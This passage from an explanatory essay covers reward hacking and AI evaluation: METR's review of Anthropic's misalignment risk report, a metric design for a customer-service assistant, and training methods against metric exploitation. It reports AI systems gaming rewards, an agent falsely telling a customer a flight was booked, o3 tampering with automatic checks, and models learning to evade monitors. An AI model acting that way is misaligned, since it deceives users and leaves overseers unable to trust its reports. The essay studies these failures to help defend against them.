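There is less reason to trust process as a replacement for numbers. Organisations can hold review meetings and file reports without learning anything, and Strathern's original complaint was about procedures. Keeping metrics separate doesn't remove the need to weigh them either, because a regulator that sees six measures still has to approve or refuse the model. A published formula for weighing them is easier to challenge than a private impression. The essay acknowledges that existing institutions can't yet work in the way it proposes, so there are no measured results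 to compare with those of ordinary testing.

### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Reasoned outside judgement already exists on a small scale. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). The argument relies on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

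Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

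A rating of "low" alone would have left out the most useful information, which is why the risk is low. If it is low because the models can't yet do much harm, the rating becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, even if the rating and the test scores stay the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues state the review's limits at the start. They describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not investigate the company's systems themselves. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. After the company commented, METR changed minor wording and improved some of its methods, but did not change any conclusions.

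Giving evaluators more access didn't ensure that the public could check their findings. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that the evidence had been redacted. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

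Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and they work in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes, but it still has no authority to stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

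In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly independent reviewer: if the public has to trust opaque judgements, nobody can turn them into standards. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether good results on alignment benchmarks mean only that the models learned in training to do well on those benchmarks.

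This is a strong argument for publishing reasons along with verdicts. The October review did so, and other researchers can dispute its claim about limited capabilities, but they can't dispute evidence that was redacted. A second reviewer with the same access and different ties would partly make up for this. The two could work separately and publish how far they agreed, even if the evidence had to stay secret.

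### A design for a customer service assistant

Suppose a company receives 1,000 enquiries a week and wants an AI assistant to handle more of them. The design below uses several parts of Manheim's catalogue, with illustrative numbers.

The *goal* is for customers to get their problems solved correctly and without unreasonable effort, whether by the assistant or a person. The managers also want to save money. They agree that at least 90% of enquiries must end in a solution, and that they will cut costs only while this holds.

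Next, they choose *metrics* and imagine how someone could game each one.

| Metric | Standard | Likely way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries with no repeat contact about the same problem within 14 days | At least 90% | Make it so difficult to get help that customers give up |
| Time to reach a person after asking for one | Under two minutes in 95% of cases, with no credit for going faster | Hide the button for asking |
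| Serious errors, such as a wrong refund or a false promise | Fewer than 1 in 200 enquiries | Define errors narrowly |
| Cost per enquiry | As low as possible once the other three standards hold | Move work on to customers |

They deliberately leave out the share of enquiries that the assistant closes.

For the *held-out measure*, an independent team interviews 100 randomly chosen customers each week, three weeks after their enquiries. The team asks whether the problem is solved and checks the answer against the customer's account records where it can. Customers who gave up may also ignore the interviewer, so the team follows up some of those who don't reply. The company never uses these answers to train the assistant or set anyone's bonus.

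For the *audit*, people from outside the support team choose 50 conversations at random after each week ends and read them, along with a record of what the assistant did to each account. In four weeks they read 200, which gives an 87% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects one conversation in 100, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in 1,000. They therefore also read every conversation about a large refund or a safety problem. Each month they discuss what they found with support staff and a few customers, who can name problems that are not in the table.

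At ten minutes each, the interviews and the random part of the audit take about 25 hours a week. That is a lot of time for 1,000 enquiries, but 100,000 would need hardly any more, because the precision of the results depends almost entirely on the size of the sample.

The company sets the *stopping rule* before it first changes the assistant. It gives each new version to a random half of its customers for four weeks and keeps the number of support staff unchanged. It then compares 200 interviews from each half and withdraws the new version if the share of solved problems is at least five percentage points lower. This test would almost certainly have caught the much larger fall in the earlier example of the chatbot with a hidden button. If the two versions were equally good, chance would trigger the rule in about one trial in 35. A real fall of five points would trigger it only about half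 the time, so the company extends the trial if the measured fall is between two and five points.

If the audit finds any serious harm, the company immediately returns to the old version. The company also stops tuning the assistant if two successive versions improve the metrics but not the interview results. It may sometimes stop too early, because the interviews can't reliably detect an improvement of a point or two. The metrics expire after a year unless the company checks that they still agree with the interviews.

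These 100 weekly interviews all cover one job. If the company also lets the assistant advise on loans, insurance and seven other subjects, each subject will get only ten interviews a week, too few to reveal anything less than a collapse.

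## How can training keep a model from exploiting its metric?

With good measurement, developers can detect that a model is exploiting its metric, but only after training has taught it to. Some training methods try to prevent this by limiting how far the model can change. Others make the metric harder to exploit, or revise the metric as the model learns.

### Charging the model for change

The usual method is the *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence (its distance from the starting model). Training then maximises

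average reward − β × KL divergence

A large β keeps the model close to where it started. The reward model learned from answers much like the starting model's, so its errors should be smallest there.

In Gans's example of a model with three possible answers, the best model for any β multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The figures below follow from that formula but do not appear in his paper.

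| β | Mean quality |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.743 |
| 1 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.555 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.400 |

The penalty works well at the right β, but with a β one-seventh as large, quality ends up far below its starting level. As with best-of-*n* sampling, the reward doesn't indicate where to stop.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the KL penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors have heavy tails. KL divergence is an average over all outputs, so a large change in the probability of a very rare output adds little to it. Suppose the starting model's answers have a probability of 1/*x*³ of earning a reward above *x*. The chance of a reward above 1,000 is then one in a billion. A new model could give such an answer once in every 100 and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward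 would be at least 10, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be only 0.15 nats. If it instead gave an answer with a reward above a million once in every 100,000, the average would still be at least 10, and the divergence would fall to 0.0003 nats. Nearly all of its answers would be no better than before.

The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow. They also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises expected quality without limit. The rewards from the two reward models they examined, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would score unusually highly, but using the best result in 1% of answers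 would have added over 13 nats of KL and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

Light tails don't make the penalty effective, though. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on an AI judge's scores, which ran from 0 to 9 and so could not have a heavy tail. They trained it with no penalty and with four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Measured by a stronger judge that stood in for the goal, the model exploited the first judge in much the same way in every case. Gao and colleagues had also found no measurable benefit from the penalty in their earlier experiments. A much heavier penalty would eventually have prevented the exploitation, but only by preventing the model from learning much.

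Two newer methods constrain the direction of training or the region it moves towards, rather than how far the model moves. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, let training move the parameters only in the directions of a trusted reference. This delayed the use of shortcuts in maths training, but the reference must itself be free of exploitation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards "flatter" regions, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the result and the reward tends to be more accurate. This method did better than a KL penalty in several language-model experiments.

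### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping ends training before quality falls, without changing the reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain the fall with geometry. They describe an agent by how often it takes each action in each situation. All the possible sets of frequencies form a solid shape with flat faces, and a reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves in the direction of the metric until it hits a face, then has to move along that face. This still raises the metric, but it may lower performance on the real goal.

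For example, suppose an agent has 12 minutes. A useful task takes two minutes and a useless one takes one. The metric is the total number of tasks completed, while the goal is to complete as many useful ones as possible. Training starts from an idle agent and increases both kinds equally until the agent does four of each and runs out of time. From then on, training can raise the metric only by replacing each useful task with two useless ones. The agent ends up doing 12 useless tasks and no useful ones.

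This suggests a stopping rule. If a developer knows that the directions of the metric and the goal differ by at most θ degrees, then any step within 90 − θ degrees of the metric's direction must improve the goal. Training should stop when no such step is left. In the example θ is 45 degrees, so the rule allows only steps within 45 degrees of the metric's direction. The slide along the face makes an angle of about 72 degrees with it, so the rule stops the agent at four useful tasks. This avoids the fall, although six were possible.

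Karwowski and colleagues use their geometric account to derive an early stopping method and prove that it avoids the fall in true reward. The method depends on how far the metric is from the goal, which developers rarely know, and a cautious guess stops training sooner. Across 30,400 runs in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent had to cross, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. The other runs had no such fall, so stopping early could only have given up improvement.

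A language model faces far too many situations for anyone to calculate these angles. Wang and colleagues list indirect warning signs instead, such as answers that become outliers in the reward model's internal representation.

### Picking at random from the best ordinary actions

*New paper* (2015) introduced *quantilisation*, a method by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the piece. A quantiliser starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as those people take. It ranks them by reward and picks one at random from the best fraction, *q*.

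If *q* is 0.1, the quantiliser chooses from the top tenth, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour:

expected harm ≤ expected harm of ordinary actions / *q*

The bound holds even if all the harmful actions have high rewards and nobody knows which actions are harmful. A KL penalty does not guarantee such a bound. In the heavy-tailed case, the new model gave one kind of answer ten million times as often as the starting model, which a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 could not do.

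In the three-answer example, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 matches the earlier rule of accepting the first answer with a reward of at least 0.6, and does better than any KL penalty. But with *q* = 0.02 it gives only the bad answer, so *q* has to be chosen as carefully as β.

The guarantee also depends on ordinary actions being reasonably safe and on what the reward leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee fails if the reward can miss unlimited benefits as well as harms. Ordinary actions might look acceptable on average only because hidden benefits offset hidden harms, and ranking by reward could select just the harmful ones.

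The bound also weakens when the agent makes repeated decisions. If an agent picks from the top tenth at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions could become up to 10^20 times as likely as it would be without that selection. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

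Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward rather than for moving forward. In all three tasks, the quantilisers, which learned from human demonstrations, did better than agents trained to maximise the reward. They also clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in the hopping task, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, so most of the protection probably came from staying close to what people did.

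### Cautious estimates and capped rewards

Developers can also make the reward harder to exploit. They can train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and combine their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the spread. Suppose three models give one answer 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 10 and 2. The second has the higher average, but taking the lowest score favours the first. When the models disagree strongly, the answer may be unlike those they were trained on.

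*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) cites earlier experiments as evidence that ensembles can effectively reduce reward hacking. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Like any group of metrics, an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share.

A *constrained reward* limits how much any one feature can add to the total. In the earlier example of a reward model that favoured ever longer answers, the developer could have given no credit for length beyond 300 words, the longest answer anyone had checked. Training would then not have pushed the model past that length, and quality would have been 21 out of a possible 25.

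Wang and colleagues describe gentler versions, in which improving a quality adds less to the total score the better that quality already is. One passes each score *r* through the function −log(1 + e^(−*r*)) before adding the scores up. Raising a poor score from −2 to 0 then adds about 13 times as much as raising a good one from 2 to 4, so the model gains less by neglecting one quality in favour of another. Developers can also require the model to stay within a limit on harm while it improves in helpfulness, instead of letting helpfulness make up for harm.

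Capping a reward doesn't help if the quality it measures is worthless. Sahoo and Shenk capped all three parts of their legal reward, and the model still almost stopped answering.

### Rubrics based on real outcomes

AI judges tend to pass work that sounds successful. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by basing a judge's rubric on actual outcomes. Their agents handled customer service for simulated shops and airlines, where software could check whether the final database was correct. The researchers gave a judge a generic rubric and 85 records of the agents' work. Wherever its verdict was wrong, they gave a language model the true result and had it revise the rubric. They then froze the rubric and tested it on 62 new records, without giving the judge the outcomes. They repeated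 the process on a shopping benchmark.

| | Generic rubric | Outcome-based rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service: failures wrongly passed | 9 of 52 | 6 of 52 |
| Customer service: successes wrongly failed | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Customer service: verdicts that were correct | 72.6% | 77.4% |
| Shopping: failures wrongly passed | 23 of 47 | 22 of 47 |

In one of the three cases that only the new rubric caught, the booking system had returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked.

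The improvement is modest. The new rubric cut false passes in customer service by a third, less than the "roughly half" reported in the paper's abstract. The two rubrics disagreed in only three cases, and if they were equally good, all three would fall on the same side one time in four. With either rubric, the judge missed most of the real successes, and six of the eight pieces of work it passed under the new rubric were failures. The judge was a small model, with 7 billion parameters. Quinn and colleagues used the rubric only to evaluate finished work, so it is unknown whether it would stay reliable if a model were trained against it.

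When software can check the outcome directly, it can supply the reward, so no judge is needed. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tuned the written instructions of a 7-billion-parameter agent against an exact check of whether it had completed household tasks in a text-based game. The resulting rules were sensible, such as not repeating an action that had no effect, and one version of the instructions raised the success rate from 64.2% to 76.1%. But o3's behaviour on METR's coding tasks shows that a capable agent may tamper with an automatic check that it can access.

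### Revising the metric as the model learns

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how people could in theory use an incomplete metric safely by changing it often enough. At each review, they reward the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = extra utility from a little more of the attribute / extra resources it uses

If the system wastes no resources, small increases in this metric are guaranteed to increase overall utility. People then have to review the metric before the system moves too far.

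In the earlier content-recommendation example, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1 divided by twice its current level, so the scarcest attributes matter most. At the start, ad revenue and engagement quality are at 1 while diversity and well-being are at 7, so the first two have seven times the sensitivity and are the right ones to reward. Once all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and utility is at its maximum, so people should stop the system. If they let it continue until the first two reach 7 and the others fall to 1, they should switch the reward to diversity and well-being.

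This guarantee requires people to know which attributes currently matter most, including ones like community well-being that they left out of the metric because they were hard to measure. The system also has to change the world slowly compared with how often people review it, and it must not interfere with their corrections. If the system might waste resources, the guarantee no longer holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in the worst case, the best people can then do is switch it off immediately.

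Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested a practical version in which a language model does the reviewing. Every five training steps, it reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for bad habits that seem to earn high rewards, and can add one new penalty. A second model checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

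reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Penalties that no longer apply drop off the list. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on counselling replies and, separately, on short stories. They measured quality with benchmarks not used in training.

| | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
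| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

On its own, the reward model gave higher rewards to the worse versions. By the end of training without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Stopping training early would have avoided the fall in benchmark scores, but the model would still have scored lower than it did with penalties.

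GLM 5.2, the model that wrote the penalties, also graded the main counselling results, which could have favoured the method. But the gap after 200 steps was slightly larger when another model, Kimi K3, did the grading. Even with the penalties, quality slipped a little from its peak, so they may delay the problem more than solve it.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model permanently by adding about 15,000 comparisons that marked the discovered habits as worse to the original set of about 30,000. A model trained on the repaired version showed the same rise and fall, mostly with different bad habits. This is good evidence that developers need to keep revising a metric during training.

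The reviewer can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in answers to at least two of the 16 prompts in a check. That works when all the prompts are alike, as they were here. If a general-purpose model picked up a habit in only one of 100 kinds of task, a check would have about a 1% chance of including at least two prompts of that kind, and the chance that at least one of 40 checks did so would be about 36%. Developers could sample more answers, but the number needed would rise with the number of tasks.

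A language model that reviews another may also have the same blind spots. Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its judge can settle on the same shortcut when they keep adapting to each other without outside evidence. They recommend tying the process to real human preferences, or training the judge to find the model's exploits.

### Keeping one check out of the reward

The benchmarks in that experiment revealed the decline because the model had not trained on them. A check has errors, but training does not directly push the model to exploit them as long as the check stays out of the reward. Once a developer adds the check to the reward, the model can raise its score by finding what the check misses.

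Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers exploit the metric, in ten equally common ways, and a check detects nine of those ways. It flags 90 answers, so the developer knows something is seriously wrong. If the developer then deducts points for every flagged answer, training may eliminate those nine ways while the tenth spreads to 60 answers. Exploitation has fallen by 40%, but the check now flags nothing, so the developer can no longer see what remains. Similarly, training a model against a monitor can teach it to avoid detection rather than to stop the behaviour.

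Using a good check in training can make sense if the developer keeps another one out of training. When that second check finds a problem, fixing the cause, such as a faulty training task, is safer than rewarding the model for passing the check.

A check can become unreliable even if it is kept out of training. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained against one AI judge could learn to fool other judges too. The check should therefore be a different kind of measure from the reward. For example, if the reward comes from an AI judge, the check could rely on experts or recorded outcomes.

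### Which method suits which failure

| Method | Main failure it addresses | Where it breaks down | Tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Answers far outside the familiar range (extremal) | Bad answers near the starting model, or heavy-tailed errors | Language model with 8 billion parameters |
| Early stopping based on geometry | Over-optimisation (extremal) | Distance between metric and goal is unknown | Small simulated worlds |
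| Quantilisation | Rare, harmful actions with high rewards (extremal) | Unsafe ordinary actions, long sequences | Three simulated tasks |
| Ensembles | Chance errors and unfamiliar answers (regressional and extremal) | Errors that all the reward models share | Language models |
| Capped or constrained rewards | One quality crowding out others | Worthless qualities, badly placed limits | Language models |
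| Outcome-based rubrics | Work that only looks successful (causal) | Outcomes that nobody can check | Judge with 7 billion parameters, not used in training |
| Penalties revised during training | New habits as they appear (extremal and causal) | Rare or well-hidden exploits | Language model with 35 billion parameters |
| Held-out check | Reveals any of these failures but prevents none | Errors it shares with the reward | Used in several of these experiments |

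None of these experiments trained a leading commercial model, though some of the methods are in use on large models. The KL term that Baldo and colleagues used comes from Kimi K2.5, and they report that recent DeepSeek and Kimi models train on rubric scores. But the use of a method doesn't show how much it helps, which would require comparing results with and without it.

Most of these methods can work together because they act on different parts of training. For chat answers, penalties revised during training and a held-out check currently have the best support. For agents that can do serious harm with a single rare action, quantilisation has the most relevant guarantee, but these agents also take long sequences of actions, where the simple form of that guarantee is weakest.
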